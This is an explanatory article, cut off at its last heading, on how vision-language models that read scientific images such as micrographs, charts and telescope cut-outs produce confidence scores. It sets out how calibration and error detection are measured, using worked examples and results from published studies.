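# Calibration and self-knowledge in vision-language models that interpret scientific images

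## What does it mean for a model to know how well it has read an image?

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text and answers in text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and smaller models that anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma 3. Researchers use these models to pull numbers out of published charts, sort telescope images, screen tissue slides and describe medical scans. Many of the answers are right, but the wrong ones tend to look just like the right ones, so users need another way to judge when to trust a reading. One option is to attach to each answer a probability that it is correct. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the model is right. Self-knowledge is a model's broader ability to tell its sound answers from its guesses and to recognise questions it cannot answer.

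### From pixels to an answer

A language model represents short pieces of text, called tokens, as lists of numbers, and a picture must be converted to the same form before the model can use it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model, and a connection that lets the language model use the encoder's output. Most encoders cut the picture into square patches, convert each patch into a list of numbers, and then mix information between patches so that each patch's numbers also reflect its surroundings.

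According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3's encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token represents a square 56 pixels wide and enters the prompt alongside the words of the question.

Large images lose detail even earlier, because the software shrinks them to fit a size limit. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6 Astra's "high" detail setting reduces an image of 2048 × 2048 pixels to 1600 × 1600 (an "original" setting keeps the full size, up to a limit). Anthropic allows at most 4,784 visual tokens per image on its high-resolution tier, each covering 28 × 28 pixels. Pathologists count dividing cells over an area of about two square millimetres, or roughly 6,500 × 4,900 pixels at ordinary scanner resolution. To fit Anthropic's limit, the software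 would have to shrink that image to about a third of its width, leaving a cell ten micrometres across about 14 pixels wide, half the width of one token. Cropping the image first avoids the problem, but a user who forgets to crop still gets an answer in the same tone as any other.

The model writes that answer one token at a time. Vo gives the formula

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

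where v is the set of visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the text. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

The formula also shows why fluent prose is poor evidence that a model has read an image well. Every factor depends on the earlier words as well as the image, and the earlier words are often enough to make the next one grammatical and plausible. If the visual tokens carry little detail or resemble nothing in the training data, the calculation still works but relies more on the text. Researchers call what a model can guess from the wording of the question alone a language prior. For example, "The chromatin is condensed, consistent with metaphase" is a likely sentence in a pathology report whether or not the image shows condensed chromatin.

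The failure is common in practice. D'Souza, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI*, review tests in which models identified the axes, legends and overall trends of materials-science charts but omitted or invented data points where the plot was dense. They conclude that a model can recognise objects and write fluently without interpreting an image reliably. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, asked sixteen models unanswerable questions about videos. When the prompt did not mention that they could decline to answer, even the model that declined most often, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so only 49% of the time.

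### What makes an image scientific

A scientific image records a measurement or observation, or presents its results. Examples include charts, micrographs (pictures taken through a microscope), medical scans, satellite scenes, and telescope cut-outs, which are small squares cropped from a sky survey around a single object. D'Souza and colleagues add spectra, reaction diagrams, and drawings of apparatus. They stress that these images are often the main record of the evidence for a claim, with the surrounding text as commentary.

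Scientific images are rarer than everyday photographs in the training data of vision-language models. Developers train these models largely on pairs of images and text from the web, and Vo lists gaps in coverage among the main weaknesses of that data. Even ChartQA, a widely used set of more than 20,000 real charts, draws on economic, social and survey graphics from websites, which D'Souza and colleagues consider substantially different from the plots in research papers.

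Reading a scientific image also takes knowledge that the image does not contain. Vo's example of an ordinary question about a photograph is how many people are on the boat. D'Souza and colleagues, by contrast, describe a test that includes the question of why experimenters measured a lead iodide film grown on sapphire at an angle of 25.95°. The angle corresponds to a lead iodide reflection and is close enough to a sapphire reflection to show how the two crystals line up. A model could transcribe every mark in the figure and still be unable to answer. OpenAI tells developers that its models are not suitable for specialised medical images such as CT scans, that they may struggle with graphs with varying line styles, and that their counts of objects may be approximate.

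The correct label for a scientific image can be harder to agree on than the number of people in a boat. For *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection* (2023), Aubreville, Wilm and colleagues collected images of 503 tumour specimens and asked experienced pathologists to mark the dividing cells. The first two pathologists disagreed on about 20% of the candidates. A third settled those cases, and the verdicts split almost evenly between "dividing" and "not dividing". Scoring a model's confidence on this dataset therefore means comparing it, for about a fifth of the candidates, with a label decided by a two-to-one vote.

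### One cell at 90%

In a hypothetical example, a researcher shows a model a picture of one cell and asks whether the cell is dividing and how sure the model is. The model writes, "Dividing, 90%."

The 90% is the model's confidence, a number meant to give the chance that the answer is correct. It is a stated confidence because the model wrote it out on request. The researcher could also compute an internal confidence, which may differ from the stated one, from the probabilities in the formula above or from the hidden activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network).

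Calibration has to be measured over many answers. This one cell either is dividing or is not, so it can't show whether 90% was the right confidence. A researcher takes all the cells for which the model gave 90% and checks how many answers are correct. If about 90% are, the model is well calibrated at that level; if only 70% are, it is overconfident. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence.

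A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give a researcher little help in finding its mistakes. Suppose it examines 1,000 cells, gets 900 right, and assigns 90% confidence to every answer. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but the scores don't show which 100 answers are wrong. Now suppose a second model also gets 900 right, and assigns 99% to each correct answer and 97% to each wrong one. This model is poorly calibrated, because the answers it rates at 97% are never correct. Yet a researcher who rechecks every answer rated below 98% will catch every mistake.

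Unlike the first model, the second has discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. The first model scores 0.5, which is chance, and the second scores a perfect 1. A researcher needs discrimination to decide which cells a person should look at again, but needs calibration to estimate from the confidences how many of the model's answers are wrong.

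The model might also have written "unknown", which is called abstention. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers rather than passes to a person. A model that abstains on every question makes no mistakes, so a low error rate means little unless the coverage is also known.

Self-knowledge is a model's ability to tell which of its answers are reliable and which questions it cannot answer. The term describes performance on tests and does not imply awareness. A model can have self-knowledge without being certain. If experts split evenly between two labels for a certain kind of cell, the best available confidence in either label is near 50%, and a model that gives 95% for all such cells is overconfident.

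### Why a reading goes wrong

Suppose the model's answer, "dividing", was wrong. The image may have been ambiguous because the cell was out of focus or lay under another one, and a competent pathologist would have hesitated too. Or the image may have been clear, but the model lacked the knowledge to read it, perhaps because it had seen few stained cells in training. The image may also not have contained the answer, however sharp it was.

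This last case occurs in practice. Ganz, Marzahl and colleagues (2024), in *Information mismatch in PHH3-assisted mitosis annotation leads to interpretation shifts*, asked 13 pathologists to mark dividing cells on slides with the standard stain. The same pathologists later repeated the task with a second image of the same tissue in view, using a stain that specifically highlights dividing cells. The group's consensus gained 308 cells. Three pathologists then examined those cells in the standard image alone, and for 172 of them, at least two judged that nothing in that image identified the cell as dividing. For more than half of the new cells, then, the best answer from the standard image would have been "cannot tell". This verdict is itself uncertain because agreement among the three reviewers was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

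The older literature distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process that produced the data and cannot. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no amount of training would improve on a forecast of 50%. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) also applies the term to questions with several acceptable answers, where a model may know the answer and still word it differently each time.

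The cells do not fit this scheme well. No further training would settle the 172 cells from the standard image alone, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, but the second stain would remove it. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work that makes the same objection more generally, that when a system can get more information, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what the system can do next. The paper instead classifies uncertainty by where it enters, separating problems in the image, problems in the wording of the question, and mismatches between the two, such as a clear question about something that a clear image does not show. This helps in practice because a poor image calls for another picture, a vague question for rephrasing, and other cases for review by a person, and a single confidence number does not indicate which is needed.

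Their division sorts inputs, so it leaves out the model's own ignorance, which may be the hardest cause to detect from the model's behaviour. A model can report that a cell is ambiguous only if it can recognise a clear one. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, tested GPT-4o-mini and several open models from 2024 and early 2025, and found that permission to answer "unknown" helped greatly on noisy everyday photographs but hardly at all on galaxies. They suspect that a model must understand an input to recognise how uncertain it is. If so, a model's confidence is least informative on the images it doesn't understand, where scientists need it most.

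### Images unlike the training data

This kind of ignorance is most likely when an image is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs in quality, source or subject from the images developers used to train the model or adjust its confidence.

Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. The distribution of images, P(x), differs between training and use, while the probability of each label given the image, P(y | x), does not. The tumour images of Aubreville and colleagues vary widely in appearance because they come from several laboratories, five scanners, and both humans and dogs. The scanners alone change the colours and depth of focus, and melanoma tissue contains specks of pigment that a program can mistake for dividing cells. What counts as a dividing cell stays the same across all these images. Accuracy may fall, and a well-calibrated model's confidence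 should fall with it.

Under concept shift, the image belongs to none of the available classes. If a pollen grain has landed on the slide and the prompt allows only "dividing" or "not dividing", neither answer makes sense and the model should decline to choose. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic shift and defines it by label sets that do not overlap. But the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for a change in the relation between the image and its label, such as when pathologists stop counting cells in the earliest stage of division because of a new guideline.

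These definitions date from a time when a researcher might train a classifier on ten categories of photograph and could list exactly what the training data contained. They suit vision-language models less well. Developers train these models on enormous collections that they mostly do not disclose, so an outsider usually cannot check whether a given telescope survey or slide archive was included. Wang and Nalisnick describe earlier exposure to the standard test sets of corrupted and unfamiliar photographs as "unknown but very likely". Lin and colleagues raise the deeper problem that a model that answers in free text has no fixed list of classes, so an object cannot be defined as new by its absence from that list.

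The two groups keep the idea usable by defining it in different ways. Wang and Nalisnick define an anomaly as whatever falls outside the categories the user has named in the prompt, so the pollen grain counts as one even if the model has seen a million pollen grains. Lin and colleagues focus on how well training covered an object, and count it as out of distribution if it is incidental to its scene or appears in an atypical form. A microscopist can't use either definition to find out whether the training data of GPT-6 Astra covers a new scanner. But if someone has adjusted the model's confidence after training by fitting a function to labelled examples (post-hoc calibration), those examples form a known, finite set, and the microscopist can at least check whether any of them came from the new scanner.

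## How is a confidence obtained from the model?

Suppose a researcher asks whether the cell in a picture is (A) dividing, (B) dying or (C) resting, and the model answers A. There are at least eight ways to attach a confidence to that answer, and they can give quite different numbers for the same cell.

Most methods for obtaining a confidence come from work on text models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that the probabilities large models gave to multiple-choice options were often well calibrated. It also introduced P(True), a method that shows a model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin et al., 2022) trained GPT-3 to write out its confidence in its arithmetic answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that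 for models tuned on human feedback, a stated confidence was often better calibrated than the token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that stated confidences were usually too high.

### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) prompts the model for an integer from 0 to 100 in a separate call after the answer, then divides it by 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead gives the model ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. In the cell example, suppose the model writes 90.

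If the token probabilities are available, a researcher can also use the numbers that the model nearly wrote. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, ask for a score from 0 to 10 and compute

c = Σₛ (s/10) · P(s)

where P(s) is the probability of the score s. If a model puts 60% on a score of 9, 30% on 8 and 10% on 5, it will usually write 9, but its expected confidence is 83%.

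### Reading the token probabilities

Suppose that, for the first token of its answer, the model gives "A" a probability of 56%, "B" 16% and "C" 8%, with the remaining 20% spread over tokens that are not options. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, keep only the options, rescale them to add up to 1, and take the largest:

c = maxₖ pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

This gives the cell 0.56 / 0.80 = 70%. They begin the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the model writes the letter first.

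*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) compared several signals of error across 18 pairings of an open model with a test of visual perception. The probability of the top token was the best signal in ten pairings, and stated confidence alone was the best in none. In the other eight, the best signal was a measure of how much the answer depended on the image, usually combined with another signal.

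An answer in free text has no single decisive letter, so a common substitute is the mean probability of its n tokens:

c = (1/n) Σᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

Suppose the model writes "The cell is dividing" with token probabilities of 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.62. The mean is 89%, although the only word that carries the diagnosis has 62%. Longer answers dilute the important words further, and a model that is sure of the diagnosis but undecided between "dividing" and "mitotic" loses confidence for no good reason. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, use a related quantity, the mean token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step:

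H = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵤ p(u | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v) log p(u | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

Here u runs over the whole vocabulary. Low entropy means the model gave one token most of the probability at most steps. Entropy has the same weakness, since it counts uncertainty about wording along with uncertainty about content.

### Asking again

A researcher can also put the same question to the model N times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and count how often the answers agree:

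c = (number of samples that give the answer) / N

If six of ten sampled answers are "dividing", three are "dying" and one is "resting", the confidence that the cell is dividing is 60%. With ten samples, this estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. A hundred samples would reduce the error to about 5 points but require ten times as much computation.

When the model answers with only a letter, repeated sampling at the standard setting approaches the 70% that the token probabilities give directly. Repeated sampling adds information when the model reasons first, because each sample then follows its own line of reasoning, and the agreement among the samples shows how far the answer depends on the line taken. The probability of the letter after a single chain of reasoning can't show this, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then.

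Counting agreement is harder in free text, because "dividing", "in mitosis" and "a mitotic figure" are the same answer in different words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group the samples by meaning before they measure the spread. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. The semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σₘ P(m) log P(m)

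where P(m) is the share of samples with meaning m, or their total probability if the model provides it. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this is 1.30 bits. It would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and 3.32 if all ten differed. Semantic entropy ranks answers from steady to scattered, but it isn't a probability of being correct. A related approach samples several captions of an image and treats their diversity as a sign of an unfamiliar subject.

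All sampling methods have the same blind spot. A model that makes the same mistake every time gets full marks for agreement.

### Training a classifier on the activations

With access to the inside of the model, a researcher can train a small program to predict whether an answer is right. The simplest version takes the hidden activations h at the end of the answer and computes

c = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher fits the weights w and b on answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong. After that, each prediction costs almost nothing.

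Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, in *ViLU*, built a more elaborate version for models that choose the closest label from a list instead of writing an answer. Their classifier receives the model's numerical representation of the image, that of the chosen label, and a blend of all the candidate labels weighted by how well they fit the image. The blend helps it detect close rivals, as when the model labels an Eskimo dog a Siberian husky with high confidence. For each answer the training penalty is

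L = −[w · y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

where y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, ŷ is the predicted chance of error, and w here is a weight that compensates for an imbalance between right and wrong answers. The method predicted errors better than the label's own probability did. But any such classifier learns from a particular set of marked answers, so slides from a new scanner can mislead it as well as the model.

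### Grading the reasoning, or declining to answer

Another approach has the model grade its own reasoning against a rubric. For the cell, the rubric might ask whether the reasoning describes the chromatin, checks for a nuclear membrane, considers a dying cell as an alternative, and reaches a conclusion that follows from these observations. With m checks and a grade gⱼ between 0 and 1 on each, the score is

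s = (1/m) Σⱼ gⱼ

An answer that passes three checks out of four scores 75%. This score becomes a probability of being right only after a researcher has measured, on many labelled answers, how often those with three passes were right. The raw score can differ from that probability because careful reasoning from a misread image can pass every check, and a model that skips a check can still be right.

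A model's verdict on its reasoning may also not depend on that reasoning. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, solve mathematical problems with images. They replaced the model's description of the image with a different one before asking for its confidence, and in about 40% of cases the confidence hardly changed. As they hid more of the reasoning, the confidence fell a little, then rose again once all of it was hidden. In 78.5% of the cases where the model had just written something like "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence moved by no more than two percentage points. These tests concern stated confidence, not rubric grades, but a researcher could test a grader in the same way by giving it reasoning with a planted error.

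The last method adds an option such as "cannot tell" to the question. This gives a decision without the probability behind it, so a researcher cannot see whether the model declines when its chance of being right is below 50% or below 90%. That threshold also depends on how the researcher words the option. Fauzan and Surya asked small open models to identify objects in photographs with simulated fog. At a visibility of 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of the questions, but "I don't know" for only 53%. SmolVLM2 chose the longer phrase for 96% of the questions about clear photographs. When the question needed only a yes or no, four of the five models declined at most 10% of the time in the same fog, although their accuracy was close to chance.

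### One cell, three confidences

The model's answer for the cell has a stated confidence of 90%, an option probability of 70% and an agreement of 60%. A researcher who accepts answers above 80% would accept this one using the first method but check it using either of the others, and can't tell from one cell which method to trust.

Confidences obtained by different methods differ just as much in real models. In the densest fog that Fauzan and Surya simulated, Qwen3-VL-4B had a mean option probability of 84% and a mean stated confidence of 61%, but it was right 31% of the time with four options to choose from. When "cannot tell" was offered as an option, the model chose it practically every time. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, stated confidence was higher than option probability, so a researcher can't assume that the same method always gives the lower confidence.

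In practice, access often decides the matter.

| Method | Extra cost per question | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | A few tokens or one short request | Text | Claimed probability |
| Probability of the chosen option | Almost none | Token probabilities | Probability |
| Mean token probability | Almost none | Token probabilities | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Agreement among samples | N answers | Text | Share of samples |
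| Semantic entropy | N answers, plus comparisons of meaning | Text | Score, 0 or higher |
| Classifier on activations | Almost none after training on labelled answers | Hidden activations | Estimated probability |
| Rubric grade | One longer request | Text | Score |
| "Unknown" option | Almost none | Text | Answer or abstention |

Companies that sell access to closed models don't provide the hidden activations, and many of their recent models don't return token probabilities either. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted the error message that several GPT-5 models return: token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". According to a developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread there, GPT-5.1 did return them with reasoning switched off, but gave an empty list if the request also fixed the format of the answer. On Google's forum,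 a user reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not. Access may differ for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and a single test request will show whether they return token probabilities.

Without token probabilities, researchers can get a graded confidence only by prompting the model for a number or by sampling several answers to the same question. Sampling multiplies the cost, so many studies of closed models use only the prompted number.

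### How good are stated numbers about images?

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) tested a wide range of models and tasks. Each model reasoned step by step, then gave its answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

The models fell into three categories. Instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, learn mainly to follow requests. Text reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and Skywork-R1V2, reason at length in words. Visual reasoning models also work with the image itself as they reason, and the only two were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

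The tasks covered four domains: questions about images from many academic disciplines (MMMU-Pro), questions about instructional videos (VideoMMMU), factual questions about pictures (Visual SimpleQA), and mathematics with diagrams (MathVista and MathVision). There were three scenarios. In the general one, the question was text beside the image. In the second, the whole question was part of the image. In the third, the models received the same content once as an image and once as text, such as a function as a plot and as an equation. This scenario used IsoBench, which has sections on mathematics, games, science and algorithms.

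The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better) and the AUROC (higher is better, 0.5 is chance) for five of the models.

| Model | MMMU-Pro, question as text | MMMU-Pro, question in the image | MathVision | IsoBench science diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.047 / 0.800 | 0.077 / 0.803 | 0.111 / 0.822 | 0.094 / 0.884 |
| o4-mini | 0.174 / 0.790 | 0.195 / 0.763 | 0.327 / 0.724 | 0.022 / 0.705 |
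| o1 | 0.245 / 0.700 | 0.303 / 0.697 | 0.447 / 0.676 | 0.080 / 0.827 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.321 / 0.689 | 0.373 / 0.691 | 0.535 / 0.674 | 0.081 / 0.538 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.392 / 0.658 | 0.431 / 0.655 | 0.580 / 0.510 | 0.146 / 0.500 |

Most models were badly overconfident. On MathVision, GPT-4.1 was right 43% of the time, with an average gap of more than 50 points between confidence and accuracy. The o3 model was far better calibrated, and accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. On MMMU-Pro, it scored 73.7% to o1's 70.4% but had a fifth of the calibration error. The pattern was similar for video and factual questions. On the hardest video questions, which ask a model to apply what a lecture taught, GPT-4.1 had a calibration error of 0.549 and o3 had one of 0.092. On Visual SimpleQA, the figures were 0.275 and 0.085.

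Most models were also worse calibrated on images than on the same content in text. Across all of IsoBench, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an error of 0.431 with images and 0.200 with text, and o1 had an error of 0.265 with images and 0.109 with text. o3 was better calibrated on images, with an error of 0.037, compared with 0.081 on text.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with images improves calibration. They may be right, but their evidence comes from two closed OpenAI models, which differ from the others in ways that OpenAI has not published. They acknowledge that they can't determine why these models did better.

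The study reports science separately only in the IsoBench section on physics and chemistry, where the pattern does not hold. The o3 model had a slightly larger calibration error than o1 and GPT-4.1. It answered 93.3% of these questions correctly, so stating 100% confidence every time would have given it an error of only 0.067. Its actual error was 0.094, so it must have been underconfident on some answers. GPT-4.1 answered 91.9% correctly, and its error of 0.081 is exactly what stating 100% confidence every time would have produced. Its AUROC was close to chance, so despite its low calibration error, its confidence scores would not have helped anyone find its mistakes.

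These are also school exercises. In one, the model has to tell which of two solutions, shown as beakers with green particles, is more concentrated. MMMU-Pro contains harder scientific material, but Xuan and colleagues report it only as part of the total, and they give no separate results for micrographs, telescope images or medical scans. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

### Wording and round numbers

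A stated confidence also depends on how the researcher asks for it. Xuan and colleagues compared four ways of asking Qwen2.5-VL 72B about the IsoBench images. The standard prompt gave a calibration error of 0.431. Asking for three guesses, each with a probability, and keeping the most confident gave 0.447. Asking for the confidence in a second turn, after the answer, gave 0.402. Their own two-stage prompt, which has the model describe the image and rate its confidence in the description before answering, gave the lowest error, 0.365. Accuracy also rose, from 53.7% to 57.0%, which would account for about half of the drop in calibration error if the model was overconfident throughout.

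Small changes in the wording of the request can also change the stated confidence. Fauzan and Surya tried three versions on photographs in the densest fog, where Qwen3-VL-2B was right 22% of the time. Its mean stated confidence was 90% with the standard wording and 73% when they asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The third version told the model to give a low number if the image was unclear, but the mean rose to 96%. Asking how likely the answer was to be correct lowered Qwen's confidence but raised InternVL3.5-2B's from 94% to 99%.

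Larger models seem to report steadier confidence when the request for it is reworded, at least on text. *Look It Up* (2025) put 100 questions to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet with two wordings of the request, and the confidence scores from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that rewording the request changed the scores more than rewording the question did, and that models with up to 32 billion parameters were the least stable. A high correlation suggests that discrimination is similar under both wordings, but calibration may still differ, because adding ten points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

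Models also tend to state the same few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models text questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its stated confidences. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68% of its answers and was right 79% of those times. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did. The pattern continued on unusual scales. For example, GPT-5.2 still chose a multiple of five 77% of the time when the scale ran from 0 to 73.

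This is a practical problem for a researcher who wants to check the least certain tenth of 10,000 readings. If 6,800 of them have a confidence of exactly 100, their confidence can't be used to rank them against each other, and a cut-off can only move in large jumps. Dai and Wang scored confidences by how much they captured of the information available for telling right answers from wrong ones, with 1 as the ideal. Moving from a 0–100 scale to 0–20 raised the score slightly, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scales from 0 to 5 and from 60 to 100 did worse than both, and on the 60–100 scale the confidences clustered even closer to the top.

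## How is calibration scored, and what do the scores hide?

Scoring calibration requires the model's confidence in each answer, c, and a mark, y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most benchmarks already supply the marks, but developers rarely publish calibration scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

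### Two signals for the same 100 micrographs

Suppose a model labels 100 micrographs and gets 90 right, and a researcher has two ways to assign confidence to its answers. Signal A is 0.90 for every image. Signal B is 0.95 for 80 images, of which the model got 78 right, and 0.60 for the other 20, of which it got 12 right.

The usual picture of calibration is the reliability diagram. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against the mean confidence. For bin Bₘ, which holds |Bₘ| answers, these are

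acc(Bₘ) = (1/|Bₘ|) Σ yᵢ and conf(Bₘ) = (1/|Bₘ|) Σ cᵢ

with both sums running over the answers in the bin. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, overconfident bins below it and underconfident bins above it. Signal A has a single point, at 0.90 on both axes. Signal B has one point on the diagonal, at 0.60, and one just above it, where the confidence is 0.95 and the accuracy 0.975.

The ECE weights each bin's vertical distance from the diagonal by the number of answers in the bin:

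ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Signal A scores a perfect 0. Signal B scores 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.02.

The AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

where c⁺ is the confidence of a random right answer and c⁻ that of a random wrong one. The 90 right and 10 wrong answers make 900 pairs. With Signal A every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. With Signal B the right answer has the higher confidence in 78 × 8 = 624 pairs and ties in 252, which gives (624 + 126)/900 = 0.83. The term for ties matters in practice, because stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense print the formula without it, and on that version Signal A would score 0, as if it ranked every pair backwards.

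The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence and the mark, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Signal A scores 0.090 and Signal B 0.068. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. Signal B wins because the score also rewards discrimination. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, it splits into three parts:

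Brier = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration here is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin departs from the overall accuracy a, and uncertainty is a(1 − a). The split is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. For Signal A the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.09. For Signal B it is 0.0005 − 0.0225 + 0.09, so the slight miscalibration raises the sum far less than separating easy images from hard ones lowers it.

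The risk-coverage curve comes closest to what a researcher does with a confidence. She accepts every answer at or above a threshold τ and checks the rest:

coverage(τ) = (answers with cᵢ ≥ τ) / N

risk(τ) = (wrong answers with cᵢ ≥ τ) / (answers with cᵢ ≥ τ)

Lowering τ traces out the curve. With Signal B she can accept the 80 images at 0.95, of which 2.5% are wrong, and check the other 20, which contain eight of the ten errors. With Signal A she can only accept everything or nothing. If she checks 20 images at random, she finds two errors on average, and about 10% of the rest are still wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes the ideal for comparison, a perfect ranking. For this model, which is 90% accurate, a perfect ranking would admit no errors until coverage passed 90%.

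| Score | Signal A | Signal B | Perfect ranking of the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.02 | Depends on the numbers used |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.068 | Depends on the numbers used |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve, ties broken at random | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.005 |

Signal A looks better calibrated, but it can't distinguish errors from correct answers. Its ECE is 0 only because its constant confidence happens to equal the model's accuracy. If the microscope drifts out of focus and accuracy falls to 50% while Signal A stays at 0.90, the ECE rises to 0.40 and the Brier score to 0.41. The AUROC is 0.5 both before and after the drift.

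None of these scores shows where a model's confidence comes from, so Yang and colleagues add a trajectory-grounding score, which measures the change in confidence when the model has access to its own reasoning.

### Nearly constant confidence in real models

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, March 2026) reports a case much like Signal A. Erol put 2,000 questions about everyday photographs to a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the model's confidence. All 2,000 confidence scores fell in the top bin, from 0.9 to 1, with a mean of 0.999. The model was right 55.6% of the time, so its ECE was 0.443.

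The same model also captioned 2,000 photographs. Its confidence again stayed in the top bin, but the ECE was only 0.087 because Erol counted 91% of the captions as right. The test was lenient, since a caption passed if it shared one content word with the reference. Stricter marking would have raised the ECE without any change in the model.

Erol warns that the 0.999 confidence may be partly an artefact of short answers. A model tuned to follow instructions can put nearly all its probability on one token of a brief reply, whatever its real chance of being right. Erol adds that the cause doesn't matter to a user, since a constant confidence can't filter anything. But the bins can't quite show that the confidence is constant. If the right answers had confidences of 0.9999 and the wrong ones 0.998, the mean and the ECE would be the same and the AUROC would be a perfect 1. Confidences bunched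 near the top may therefore still be useful, and computing the AUROC from the unrounded values would show whether they are.

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) measured both calibration error (ECE) and how well confidence separates correct answers from mistakes (AUROC). In July 2026, it tested Qwen2-VL-2B on 100 photographs of food, each in its original form and in 18 degraded versions. Accuracy averaged 90%. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56, while its mean token probability had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.95. A researcher who chose between them by ECE would have picked stated confidence, which was almost useless for finding mistakes.

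Ferdous therefore recommends AUROC as the main score, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful for deployment than calibration because it ignores the actual confidence values. Which score is more useful depends on whether the user has labelled examples. With a few hundred labelled images from her own microscope, a researcher can find the confidence threshold that gives an acceptable error rate, and then only the ranking matters. Without them, she has to assume that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

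### Does calibrating a model make its errors harder to find?

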